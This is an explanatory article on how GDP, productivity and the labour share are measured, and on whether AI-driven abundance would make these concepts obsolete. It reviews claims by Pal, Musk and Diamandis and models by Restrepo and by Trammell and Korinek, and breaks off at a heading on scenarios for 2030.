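# Whether AI could make GDP, labour and productivity obsolete as economic concepts

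## What GDP, productivity and the labour share measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a period. Governments, central banks and investors treat it as the main measure of an economy's size. They read it alongside labour productivity, which is real output per hour worked, and the labour share, which is the fraction of national income that people receive as pay for work.

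Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has led some investors and technologists to argue that GDP, labour and productivity will soon be useless as economic concepts (the obsolescence claim). They expect AI and robots to bring radical abundance, a state in which most goods and services cost almost nothing because machines produce them. Some of them would instead judge an economy by how much useful cognitive work it gets from each unit of energy. Many economists answer that the concepts will survive, though they disagree about how fast AI will make economies grow and how much the statistics need fixing. Part of the dispute is about definitions, since someone who expects prices to fall almost to zero and someone who expects explosive growth in real GDP may be describing the same economy.

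### One total, three ways to reach it

The word "final" in the definition excludes anything that one producer buys from another and uses up in making something else. Suppose an economy has two firms, a sawmill and a furniture maker. The sawmill cuts timber on its own land and sells $400 of planks to the furniture maker, which makes them into tables and sells those to households for $1,000. The two firms' sales total $1,400, but households got only $1,000 worth of tables, whose price already includes the price of the planks.

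| | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Value added | Wages | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawmill | $400 | $0 | $400 | $300 | $100 |
| Furniture maker | $1,000 | $400 | $600 | $450 | $150 |
| Both | $1,400 | $400 | $1,000 | $750 | $250 |

Value added is a producer's sales minus what it buys from other producers. Suppose a sawmill with no suppliers sells $400 of planks to a furniture maker, which sells the finished furniture to households for $1,000. When the two firms' value added is summed, the planks are added as the sawmill's sales and subtracted as the furniture maker's purchase, so the total is the $1,000 that households spent. It also equals the incomes earned at the two firms, because whatever a firm does not pay to suppliers goes to its workers or stays with its owners. If the furniture maker bought the sawmill, total sales would drop from $1,400 to $1,000, but GDP would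 stay at $1,000.

Statisticians can measure GDP as final spending, as value added or as incomes. The spending measure adds consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles the US national accounts, and its *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) gives a GDP of $29.3 trillion for 2024. Consumer spending was $19.9 trillion of that, about 68%, and fixed investment was $5.2 trillion. Consumers spent $6.9 trillion on housing, utilities and health care, more than they spent on all goods.

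Investment counts as final spending because buildings and machines last for years instead of being used up in making other products. Statisticians subtract imports because the other spending items include foreign-made goods. For example, the economist James Hamilton wrote in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that AI investment was making a big contribution to US spending, but that firms imported much of the equipment, so it added less to GDP on net.

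BEA also breaks GDP down by industry, as value added, and publishes alongside it a series called gross output, which includes the sales between firms that GDP nets out. The two can grow at quite different rates. BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) shows real gross output growing at an annual rate of 5.0% in the second quarter of 2026, against 2.2% for real GDP, as producers bought much more from suppliers, at home and abroad, than in the previous quarter.

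On the income side, a Federal Reserve table for the third quarter of 2025 shows that employees received $15.8 trillion in compensation, at an annual rate. Owners' net operating surplus (profits, rents, interest and the earnings of the self-employed) was $7.6 trillion, depreciation was $5.1 trillion, and taxes on production less subsidies were $2.2 trillion. These add up to $30.7 trillion. GDP measured by spending was $31.1 trillion in the same quarter, and a companion Federal Reserve table records the gap of about $0.4 trillion as a "statistical discrepancy". The two totals are equal by definition, but BEA estimates them from different surveys and tax records. The difference, a little over 1%, gives a rough idea of the error in a good set of national accounts.

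### Taking prices out

All the dollar figures so far are nominal, meaning they value output at the prices of the time. Nominal GDP rises when a country produces more, but also when prices go up. Real GDP removes price changes so that it tracks the volume of output. Statisticians calculate it by dividing nominal GDP by a price index called a deflator. Suppose the furniture maker produces twice as many tables and the price of a table halves. Households still spend $1,000, so nominal GDP is unchanged. The deflator falls from 1 to 0.5, so real GDP doubles to $1,000 ÷ 0.5 = $2,000.

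According to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), nominal GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in that quarter and real GDP at 4.3%. The same division gives 1.062 ÷ 1.043 ≈ 1.018, so the prices of what the country produced rose at an annual rate of about 1.8%.

Real GDP growth depends on which prices go into the index. In the same release, the price index for gross domestic purchases rose 2.7%. That index covers what Americans buy, including imports and excluding exports, whereas the GDP deflator covers what they produce. Dividing the same nominal GDP by the purchases index would have given real growth of 3.4%, almost a full point lower.

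BEA deflates detailed categories of goods and services separately, adds them up with an index formula (the choice of formula matters when some prices fall very fast), and expresses the result in "chained 2017 dollars". For some goods, price and volume are easy to separate. BEA estimates spending on new cars, for example, by multiplying the number sold by the average price. Law firms and hospitals report receipts, but legal advice and health have no obvious unit to count. An error in the price index for such a service causes an error in real GDP in the opposite direction. If statisticians miss a two-point fall in the service's price, they miss two points of growth in its real output.

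### Productivity

Labour productivity is real output divided by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the US figures, counts the hours of employees, the self-employed and unpaid workers in family firms. Its headline series covers nonfarm business. It leaves out government and nonprofit institutions because statisticians estimate much of their output from the cost of producing it, and such estimates reveal little about how much an organisation achieves with what it spends.

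BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%. Productivity has grown by an average of 2.2% a year since 1947, but by only 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. It has therefore recovered from a weak stretch and is growing at roughly its post-war pace. Manufacturing productivity fell by 0.1% over the same year.

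Output per hour can rise because workers have more or better equipment, or because firms have found better ways of using the equipment and people they already had. Growth accounting separates the two. It splits the growth of output like this:

*output growth = (capital's share × capital growth) + (labour's share × labour growth) + total factor productivity growth*

The shares are the fractions of income that labour and capital receive. Using them as weights assumes that firms pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output. Under that assumption, if labour earns 60% of income, 1% more labour should raise output by about 0.6%. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain.

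Suppose capital earns 40% of income and grows by 5%, labour earns 60% and grows by 1%, and output grows by 4%. Capital accounts for 2.0 points of output growth and labour for 0.6, which leaves 1.4 points of TFP growth. Output per unit of labour grew by 3%, of which 1.6 points came from each worker having more capital (0.4 times the four-point gap between capital and labour growth) and 1.4 from TFP. For individual industries, BLS also counts energy, materials and purchased services as inputs, and BLS (2025) describes what is left over as the effect of technological change, reorganised production and other efficiency gains.

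Over long periods, TFP is the nearest thing economists have to a gauge of technology, but it is much rougher year by year. BEA (2026) puts the TFP index for US private business at 107.5 in 2024, with 2017 set at 100. The index had risen 1.5% in a year and about 15% since 2004, or 0.7% a year on average. But it fell by about 1% in 2008, and by about 1% again in 2022 after rising nearly 4% the year before. The 2008 fall happened because demand collapsed and firms kept machines and staff that they could not fully use, not because they lost technical knowledge. TFP is calculated as a residual, so it includes the effect of this unused capacity, as well as errors in the deflators. One or two years of strong TFP growth are therefore weak evidence that a new technology has arrived.

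### The labour share

The weight on labour in the growth-accounting formula is the labour share. A little algebra ties it to productivity:

*labour share = (hourly pay × hours) ÷ (price × output) = (hourly pay ÷ price) ÷ (output ÷ hours) = real wage ÷ labour productivity*

In any economy with paid work, the labour share equals hourly pay divided by output per hour, by definition. In the economy of planks and tables, wages are $750 out of $1,000, so the labour share is 75%. If the workers put in 25 hours, they earn $30 an hour and produce $40 an hour. If new machinery then doubles their output per hour to $80, at unchanged prices, and their pay rises to $45 an hour, they earn 50% more per hour but the labour share falls to 56%. A falling labour share therefore means that pay has lagged behind productivity, which can happen whether pay is rising quickly, standing still or falling.

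The US labour share fell to 52.7% of nonfarm business output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to BLS. Over the year, hourly compensation rose 4.2%, or 0.7% after adjusting for consumer prices, while productivity rose 2.4%. The 0.7% and 2.4% figures don't fit the identity exactly, because it requires pay to be deflated by the price of what workers produce, and consumer prices cover a different basket. The same release also shows income shifting from labour to profits. Among nonfinancial corporations, labour costs per unit of output fell 0.8% over the year and profits per unit rose 18.7%.

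The level of the labour share depends partly on convention. A self-employed plumber's income is part wage and part return on the van and tools, and no record separates the two. BEA's *Relation of NIPA GDP to BLS Private Sector Current Dollar Output* (2026) notes that BLS assigns a portion of such income to labour. In the Federal Reserve's figures for the whole economy, employees' compensation alone is about 51% of all income, but this ratio differs from the BLS share in both definition and coverage. It is therefore safer to compare one series over time than to compare different series.

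### What GDP leaves out, and who relies on it

GDP measures production for the market, and its designers never meant it to measure how well people live. Simon Kuznets, the economist who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, warned Congress in 1934 against inferring a nation's welfare from them. GDP counts paid childminding but not a parent's care of their own child at home. It also leaves out leisure, so a country that took all its productivity gains as shorter hours would show no growth. Nor does it include consumer surplus, the difference between what people pay for something and the most they would have paid. Drinking water, for example, makes up a tiny share of GDP despite its enormous importance to welfare.

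Convention as well as principle determines what GDP includes. BEA counts some things that nobody pays for, including the rent homeowners would pay if they rented their homes, the food farm families grow and eat, and banking services provided without a fee. Statisticians could also impute a value for housework or free software. They have mostly kept such estimates in separate accounts, because the more of GDP they impute, the less useful it is for managing an economy in which people earn, spend and owe actual money.

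Governments and central banks use GDP to set policy. The European Union's budget rules take a deficit of 3% of GDP and a public debt of 60% as their reference values, and NATO members agreed in 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035. Finance ministries forecast tax revenue from nominal GDP. When central banks set interest rates, they compare real GDP with their estimate of what the economy can produce without pushing up inflation, and they watch whether pay is growing faster than productivity. Debts and taxes are sums of money, so a government's debt could become harder to repay even while real output grew rapidly, if prices were falling faster still.

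These users often have to act on early estimates, which rely on partial data. BEA first put real GDP growth for the third quarter of 2026 at 3.4% and raised it to 4.3% a month later. BLS then raised its estimate of productivity growth for the quarter from an annual rate of 3.6% to 4.9%. For some industries, including legal services and child care, BEA extrapolates its first estimate from payroll figures and its judgement about the trend, and uses actual receipts only from the second estimate. If a law firm used AI to take on more clients without hiring anyone, the added output would hardly show up in GDP until then.

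## The claim that these measures will stop working

Some people expect AI and robots to change the economy so much that GDP, wages and productivity would mean little even if statisticians measured them perfectly. The best-known are investors and entrepreneurs, who have made their case mostly in sales pages, podcasts, newsletters and posts on X. Their arguments vary a good deal.

### Raoul Pal and David Mattin

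Raoul Pal, a macroeconomic analyst who co-founded the financial media company Real Vision, runs its investment research service, *The Exponentialist*, with David Mattin, who writes a newsletter on technology and society. On the service's sales page, they predict an "economic singularity" by about 2030, which they define as a convergence of technologies and economic trends that leads to "the total destruction of the GDP equation". Their reason is that "Robots + AI = Infinite Population and Productivity Growth".

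A country's output (GDP) is the number of people working multiplied by what each of them produces (productivity), so GDP grows at roughly the growth rate of the workforce plus the growth rate of productivity. Ageing populations slow the growth of the workforce, and productivity in rich countries has rarely grown by more than a few per cent a year. But a firm can copy AI software as often as its chips allow, and factories can build robots far faster than a country can raise new workers. Pal and Mattin conclude that AI and robots would remove the limits on both the workforce and productivity.

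Pal gives the theory behind this in *The Universal Code*, an essay on the Substack account randommacro394532. The handle is anonymous, but the framework is his. *Five Months to Change Everything*, published by Live Bitcoin News, credited him with a theory of the same name and central principle, and Audible lists a talk called *The Universal Code* that he gave in Miami in 2026. The essay also builds on his "Everything Code", which Real Vision advertises as the framework behind his premium research.

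He begins with a claim about physics, that everything is computation, and derives four laws from it. The first is "The Universe evolves to maximise intelligence output per unit of energy". By intelligence he means information that lets a system model its surroundings and respond to them better. Systems that get more of it from the same energy survive, he argues, and the rest die out. On this account life is more efficient than chemistry, civilisation more efficient than biology, and AI more efficient than civilisation. (The other three laws concern compression, coordination and the spread of ideas.)

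Pal then applies the first law to the economy, arguing that markets send capital wherever intelligence grows fastest, which now means software and automation. He thinks the machines that workers compete with will always be more energy-efficient, so wages stop being a stable way to distribute income. AI agents and robots become "the new demographics", a population that works continuously, never retires and hardly consumes. He writes that "Economic growth decouples from human population" and that productivity decouples from employment.

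Pal and Mattin sell investment research based on this thesis. A subscription costs $799 for six months or $1,500 for a year and includes a model portfolio and options trades. Their financial interest is clearest in how urgently they sell it. Pal tells potential subscribers that they have four years "to make as much money as possible". In the essay, however, he calls the economic singularity "not a prediction" but a boundary condition, and wonders whether investment returns will matter in a world of abundance.

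### Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has said more about money than about GDP. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that work would become optional and people would receive a "universal high income", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025). He also said that money "disappears as a concept" once AI and robots can meet every human need. He thinks of money as "a database for labor allocation", a record used to decide who works on what, so he sees no use for it when nobody has to work.

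In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, Elon Musk predicted an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of" and invited listeners to check his prediction in 2036 (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026, transcript). Lichtenberg (2026) reported his reasoning in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*. Musk argued that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, so it loses its purpose once machines make more of both than anyone could consume.

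In February 2026 Musk posted that the economic system would use "Just mass and energy" instead of dollars, as Finviz's *In Musk We Trust?* (2026) reported. He was replying to a user who had estimated that solar-powered computing in orbit could grow from 100 gigawatts in its first year to 16 million terawatts by its thirtieth, which would require it to almost double every year for 29 years. In July he argued that humanity uses far less than a trillionth of the Sun's output, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Economy Will Be Measured in Energy, Not Money*. That is correct, since the world uses roughly 20 terawatts and the Sun emits about 380 trillion. Benzinga's article also states that GDP would become less useful than raw throughput, but this is the outlet's paraphrase and does not appear in Musk's quoted words.

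Musk still makes his forecasts in terms of GDP. ForkLog reported that on 24 December 2025 he predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years "if applied intelligence is proxy for economic growth, which it should be". In September 2026 he told G20 finance ministers that AI would probably enlarge the world economy by 20 to 30%, or $20 trillion to $30 trillion a year, according to Bernama's *Musk Forecasts AI To Boost Global Economy By 20-30 Pct* (2026). He also said humanoid robots could make the gain ten times larger, according to The Standard's *Elon Musk says AI will add US$30 trillion to global economy*.

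Musk also has a stake in this. He wants robots to account for 80% of Tesla's value, although Tesla has delayed their production several times (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future*). SpaceX, which now owns his AI company, plans to put data centres in orbit.

### Peter Diamandis and Alex Wissner-Gross

Diamandis founded XPRIZE, which runs prize competitions for new technology. Wissner-Gross is a physicist and computer scientist who founded the company Physical Superintelligence. Daily Friend's *The giddy side of AI* (2026) places both in an "abundance movement", which it describes as more a recurring mood among technologists and investors than an organisation. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross's book-length essay *Solve Everything* sets out a plan for reaching abundance by 2035.

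Their plan depends on the price of machine cognition falling towards the price of electricity. Wissner-Gross writes in his newsletter, The Innermost Loop, that this is happening and that AI will therefore remove the last bottleneck, "scarce expert attention". In each field, people would first agree on a demanding test that pays out when someone passes it, then use computing power until someone does. Even fields that nobody can yet measure properly would become routine and reliable. The two men expect mathematics, code and physics to reach this point in 2026 and 2027, chemistry and biology between 2028 and 2031, and energy, food and infrastructure by 2035. Their forecast is conditional, and they also describe one scenario in which advertisers and grant-seekers capture AI and another in which a safety disaster freezes progress.

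They write more about company accounts than national statistics. In their scenario for 2026, boards judge firms by "Return on Cognitive Spend" instead of EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), and a firm that cannot show what intelligence it gets from every dollar of electricity is effectively bankrupt. They imagine every citizen having a "Compute Wallet" by 2035. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has proposed a related measure based on tokens.

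### Four propositions

Taken together, these texts contain four separate propositions:

1. The prices of most goods and services will collapse.
2. Output will no longer depend on how many people work, or on how hard.
3. Energy will be the last thing that is scarce.
4. GDP, labour and productivity will therefore stop being useful concepts.

Someone could accept any of the first three and still reject the fourth. The speakers also support them unevenly.

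**Prices.** Musk and Wissner-Gross both predict falling prices, for different reasons. Musk told an interviewer to expect deflation, because the supply of money could not keep up with the growth of output, as Fortune (2025) reported. His reasoning follows the quantity theory of money:

*money supply × velocity = price level × real output*

Velocity is the number of times people spend each unit of money in a year. Suppose real output doubles in a year, the money supply grows by 10% and velocity stays the same. The price level then falls by 45%, to 1.10 ÷ 2 = 0.55 of what it was.

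The arithmetic is right, but Musk only asserts the premise about money. Central banks can create money electronically at almost any speed. Musk suggests that governments should "issue people cheques", according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, and cheques financed with new money would push prices back up. Falling prices are also a poor test of abundance. If prices and incomes both fell by 45%, nobody could buy more than before. People are better off in his example because real output doubled, and real output is what real GDP tries to measure.

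Wissner-Gross and Diamandis argue from costs. Competition tends to push the price of a product down to the cost of making one more unit, which for work done by an AI model is mainly electricity and the use of chips. This is a good reason to expect cheap legal drafts and code. But it still leaves a price floor above zero, and it applies directly only to things whose cost is mostly thinking. The price of a house also includes land, concrete and the wait for a building permit. For such things they rely on their timetable, and their confidence that each field will keep to it exceeds the evidence they give.

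**Output without people.** The argument is most substantial on this point, and Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist who shares much of Musk's optimism, puts it most clearly. In Lichtenberg's summary of his view, the microprocessor and the internet amplified what people could do with their brains, whereas AI can substitute for the brain. If machines could do every task, including building more machines, the size of the population would no longer limit output. This conclusion depends on machines being able to do every task, which Pal assumes without arguing for it.

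Even if that assumption is granted, the equation that Pal and Mattin want to scrap would still hold. Take an economy of 100 workers who each produce $100 of goods a day, and add 900 robots that each produce as much as one worker. Output rises from $10,000 to $100,000 a day. An economist could count the robots as workers, which makes the population ten times larger and leaves productivity unchanged, or as capital, which leaves the population unchanged and makes productivity ten times higher. Total growth is the same either way. Predicting infinite growth in both population and productivity, as the slogan does, risks counting the same machines twice.

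The meaning of the split would change. Productivity has mattered to ordinary people partly because pay has tended to follow it over the long run. If most of the rise in productivity came from machines that other people own, workers could learn little about their own prospects from output per hour. Pal has a point about this, but he has less to say about who would buy the output. The robots he describes hardly consume, and he asks who will end up with the value they create but doesn't answer. Khosla doubts that governments will share out the gains, and he told Musk that money will stop mattering only "if the politics permits this great abundance".

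**Energy.** Pal asserts his first law but gives no unit for intelligence and no figures for the efficiency of workers, firms or AI models, so nobody could check it. The law also comes close to being true by definition, because he treats a system's survival as the sign that it used its energy well. Musk's version is easier to test. He told the G20 that AI chips would be short of at least 15 gigawatts of power by 2027, with chip output growing by 40 to 50% a year and power supply failing to keep up. A shortage like that would make energy an important constraint, but not necessarily the only one. The speakers disagree about what else is scarce. Musk adds mass, and Wissner-Gross names expert attention. Pal says heat, materials and coordination will limit computing as it grows, and he expects meaning to become scarce as well.

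Musk's addition of mass creates a problem for an economy without money. He accepts that mass and energy are interchangeable in theory but treats them as separately scarce in practice. Suppose one robot takes 50 kilograms of metal and 2,000 kilowatt-hours to make, and another takes 80 kilograms and 1,000 kilowatt-hours. Comparing their total resource use requires an exchange rate between kilograms and kilowatt-hours, which is a price. With enough such prices, a statistician could add up an economy's output in kilowatt-hours much as BEA does in dollars. The result would still be GDP, measured in a different unit.

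The claim that these concepts will become obsolete is the least argued part of the case. The people who make it mostly assert it and keep using the concepts. Musk calls applied intelligence a proxy for growth, which still treats growth as the thing to be measured. Diamandis and Wissner-Gross include dollars in their replacement for EBITDA. Pal's sales page predicts the destruction of the GDP equation, but his essay describes an economy that "continues to expand".

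Intelligent Internet, an AI company, comes closer to making an argument. It points out that official figures would show the education sector shrinking if AI gave everyone an excellent free education, and the health sector shrinking if AI kept people out of hospital. It concludes that GDP captures the industries AI destroys but not the possibilities it creates. This is a fair description of nominal value added, which falls when a paid service becomes free. But the objection is close to Kuznets's 1934 point that national income is a poor guide to welfare. Governments would still need to know how much income they could tax, and lenders would still want to know whether borrowers could repay.

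The argument that money will vanish has a similar problem. Bellofiore and Vertova (2026) reply in *The billionaire who did away with money* that Musk confuses the ability to produce things with the right to have them. The world already grows enough food for everyone, they note, and people still go hungry. They also cite his remark in the same interview that his wealth gives him control over the direction of his companies. That control would stay scarce however many robots there were, because two people cannot both decide what SpaceX builds next. If money is a database for allocating labour, it also allocates land, electricity and ownership, and Musk expects at least one of those to stay scarce.

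Pal's essay raises another problem for his own yardstick, intelligence per unit of energy. He thinks that as intelligence becomes cheap, people will most value community, sport, ritual and shared experience, which he calls valuable because they are inefficient. An economy judged by his yardstick would get little or no credit for any of them.

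## The view that the measures survive but take extreme values

Several economists accept Pal and Musk's premise that machines could one day do all the work people do now, and analyse it with standard economic tools. They conclude that growth, wages and the labour share could reach values no country has ever recorded, but not that the concepts would fail. Their results would be hard to state without those concepts.

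### Two kinds of work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo starts from an economy that has developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn compute, the computing work that chips do, into any kind of useful work. Every task can therefore be done with a finite amount of compute, though an hour's worth of human surgery might take far more than an hour's worth of bookkeeping. He also assumes that the stock of compute grows without limit over time but is limited at any moment, and that compute used to run a factory cannot also diagnose patients.

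The definition covers physical work, since computers can control machines, and work that seems to need a human touch. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep sick children from a far better machine doctor because it lacked that touch, and he suggests that enough compute can make up for whatever a machine lacks. He therefore treats therapy and nursing as possible to copy, though doing so takes a lot of compute. Much of the model depends on this premise, which he supports with thought experiments rather than data.

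He then divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The amount of bottleneck work must keep increasing as the economy grows, or its price will rise without limit. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount while the economy grows, without becoming exorbitantly expensive. He suggests crafts, literature, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as examples, and adds that academic economics may be another.

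In the long run, machines do all the bottleneck work. Suppose that only people can drive lorries while AI does everything else. As compute grows and the number of drivers doesn't, factories make more goods than the drivers can deliver, and an extra lorry trip becomes more and more valuable. Copying a driver's work takes a finite amount of compute, so the trip is eventually worth more than the compute, and firms automate it. Supplementary work may never be automated. If a potter's day of work is worth $60 and copying it would take $100 of compute, firms will use the compute elsewhere and the potter will keep the job.

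This seems to contradict David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, which people often cite as a reason why humans will always have something to specialise in. Ricardo showed that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. But as Restrepo points out, the principle requires only one of the two to specialise. In his model AI plays the part of a country so much larger than its partner that it makes both goods, and its costs fix the prices at which the smaller country can sell.

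Restrepo writes that much of today's work may turn out to be inessential for growth, in which case firms may never automate it. Which work is essential depends on what people want in future and what dangers they face, and he offers his lists only as illustrations. Fortune (2026) presented his claim more strongly, as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough to replace.

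### From multiplying to adding

Automating the last bottleneck changes how labour and compute combine to produce output. Suppose the economy of 100 workers who each produce $100 of goods a day has two jobs, growing food and delivering it. Daily output in dollars is 200 × √(farm work × delivery work), with both measured in worker-days, so output is zero if either job is left undone.

1. People do both jobs, with 50 workers on each. Output is 200 × √(50 × 50) = $10,000, and the wage is $100.
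2. AI learns to farm, and the economy has enough compute to do the work of 10,000 farm workers. All 100 people move to delivery. Output is 200 × √(10,000 × 100) = $200,000. One more delivery worker would add about $1,000, so that is what employers pay.
3. AI learns to deliver as well. People and compute now form a single pool of 10,100 workers' worth of effort, which the economy splits evenly between the two jobs. Output is 200 × √(5,050 × 5,050) = $1,010,000. One more worker adds one more to the pool, which raises output by $100.

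While people alone could deliver food, output depended on compute multiplied by labour, so extra compute made every worker more valuable. Once AI can do both jobs, output depends on compute plus labour:

*Y = A × (L + C)*

Y is output, L is the number of workers, and C is compute in worker-equivalents, the number of workers whose work it could do. A is what one worker-equivalent produces, here $100. Restrepo proves that an economy ends up with this additive form whatever formula it started from, provided that doubling every input doubles output. In his full version, workers differ in skill, and each person counts as the amount of compute needed to copy the most demanding task they can do. Any supplementary work that firms leave to people adds a term that does not grow with compute.

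The equation implies that wages converge to the opportunity cost of the compute that could do the same work. For example, a firm that needs a day of delivery work can hire a person or use compute that would earn $100 doing something else. It won't pay a person more than $100, and competition from other employers stops it from paying less. People in supplementary jobs that firms don't automate, like the potter, earn less than the opportunity cost of the compute that could replace them, because otherwise firms would automate their jobs too.

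With 100 workers and A fixed at $100, adding compute gives these results:

| Compute (worker-equivalents) | Output per day | Output per worker | Daily wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | $100 | $100 | 100% |
| 900 (C = 9L) | $100,000 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 99,900 (C = 999L) | $10,000,000 | $100,000 | $100 | 0.1% |

The labour share is L ÷ (L + C), so it tends to zero as compute grows. But the wage has not fallen. Workers together still earn $10,000 a day, while total income has grown a thousandfold.

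The usual identities hold even at these extremes. Dividing the real wage by labour productivity, $100 ÷ $100,000, gives the same 0.1% labour share. Productivity is no longer a guide to pay, as Pal expects, but without GDP and the labour share nobody could state that 99.9% of a vastly larger output goes to the owners of compute. The model assumes that output is a single quantity with a single price. It is a separate question whether statisticians could calculate such a figure while prices collapse and new goods appear.

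A labour share near zero also requires far more compute than exists today. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and cites estimates for the human brain that start at around 10¹⁵. Even at that lowest estimate, and even if AI could already do every job as efficiently as a brain, today's computers could replace only about a million of the world's 8 billion people, or one in 8,000. He cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would make the human contribution negligible, but physical limits may stop growth long before then.

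### How far wages could fall

In the food economy, the wage fell from $1,000 to $100 when AI learned to deliver. Restrepo distinguishes two paths to full automation, only one of which involves such a fall. If AI's abilities outpace the supply of compute, firms automate each job only when they can spare the compute for it, so workers have time to move and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are limited by AI's abilities, they automate each job as soon as AI can do it. Workers who earned a premium because only they could do a bottleneck job then lose that premium suddenly. The food economy took this second path because its compute was already available.

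Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked there as people used to. They would produce as much as before, so they would earn the old wage. If they had earned less than that outside the zone, their move would raise the whole economy's output. In a competitive economy, no such gains remain, so wages outside the zone must be at least as high as the old wage.

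The old wage in this guarantee is the wage in an economy with no compute, like the $100 at the start of the food example, so the guarantee would not have prevented the fall from $1,000. It covers only the sum of all wages, so people with particular skills can still lose. It also fails if something other than people and compute is scarce. Workers in the zone need farmland, and they couldn't work as people used to if AI firms had bid up the rent. Restrepo accepts this but replies that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise. Even then, workers who own no land could lose.

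The constant wage in the table also depends on constant technology. When Restrepo lets AI do scientific research too, technology improves at the growth rate of compute divided by β, where β is larger the faster new ideas become harder to find. If compute grows by 30% a year and β is 3, technology improves by 10% a year and output grows by 40%. By the same equations, the wage rises by 10% a year while the labour share falls towards zero. Growth stays finite because compute grows at a steady rate. In *Discussion*, their formal comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2026) praised him for defining AGI in economic terms and called the result "a possible — and radical — future".

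### Machines that build machines

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. But the economy produces its own chips and robots, so growth in output can feed back into the number of machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviewed the models that contain such feedback loops. They start from two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957: in industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share stays roughly constant. Both regularities persist because machines and workers complement each other. Extra machines add little without people to run them, so lasting growth, at about 2% a year, has come from technology that makes workers more productive.

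Automating production would remove this limit. If machines can do anything workers can, they can also build more machines. Suppose that each machine builds 0.3 new ones a year and the owners reinvest everything. The stock of machines then grows by 30% a year without any new invention. If technology also improves, so that each machine builds 0.4 the next year and 0.5 the year after, growth keeps accelerating. People might save less in response, but Trammell and Korinek find that this would not stop the acceleration under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future spending. As long as engineers can build machines that do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying, so the process does not need a sudden breakthrough.

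The effect of automating research is harder to predict. In the growth model that Trammell and Korinek use most, ideas get harder to find as technology advances, so steady progress requires ever more researchers. If machines do the research, better technology raises output, higher output pays for more machines, and more machines produce better technology. Whether this loop produces explosive growth depends on how much extra research effort speeds up discovery, relative to how quickly ideas get harder to find. If that ratio is above 1, automating research is enough by itself. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated the ratio at about one third for the economy as a whole. At that value, automating research would raise the long-run rate of technical progress only from one third of the population growth rate to one half.

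Other evidence points to faster growth. The same ratio is about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software. Rapid growth in computing capacity could also cause a temporary boom. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI matched the brain's efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. Growth could still be limited because some experiments have to run one after another however many researchers there are, and firms may invest less in a new product if they expect a rival to replace it within weeks.

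With both production and research automated, most of the models produce growth so fast that output becomes infinite at a definite date. Trammell and Korinek expect natural resources to slow growth eventually, but only after a substantial period of acceleration. Their main cases, in which inventors concentrate on improving machines and not on making workers more productive, come out as follows:

| What machines can do | Growth of output | Labour share | Wages |
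|---|---|---|---|
| Production, as close but imperfect substitutes for workers | Keeps accelerating | Tends to zero | Keep accelerating |
| Production, as perfect substitutes for workers | Keeps accelerating | Tends to zero | Stagnate |
| Production, as perfect substitutes, with land or minerals scarce | Much faster than now, but steady | Tends to zero | Tend to zero |
| Research only | Anything from little change to explosive | Probably stays above zero | Depend on production |
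| Production and research | Explosive in most cases | Tends to zero | May rise or fall |

In these models, scarce resources would not prevent very fast growth. Land and other natural resources earn less than 5% of income today. If they earned 5% and machines earned the rest, the growth rate would be the rate of technical progress divided by 0.05. Technical progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% if capital earned a third of income, roughly its share now.

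The models' predictions about wages vary much more. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have the same skills as residents, wages don't change once investors have supplied the extra equipment. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade and residents earn more as a group, although those who compete most directly with the newcomers may lose. But wages can fall if robots become so profitable that investors stop buying the tools and buildings that make human workers productive, or if robots' use of land raises its price. Demand for human work could also continue after machines can do it. Engines took over most of the work of horses and sailboats, yet spending on horses and sailboats has not fallen to zero. People may likewise go on paying for human childminders, athletes and priests.

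In the economic data so far, growth has not accelerated and machines still complement workers. But Trammell and Korinek warn that an explosion beginning in research labs would show little sign in economic statistics beforehand, so the lack of any sign now is weak evidence against one. GDP could therefore be a poor early warning of an explosion and still be the right way to measure it once it arrived.

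### Three scenarios for 2030

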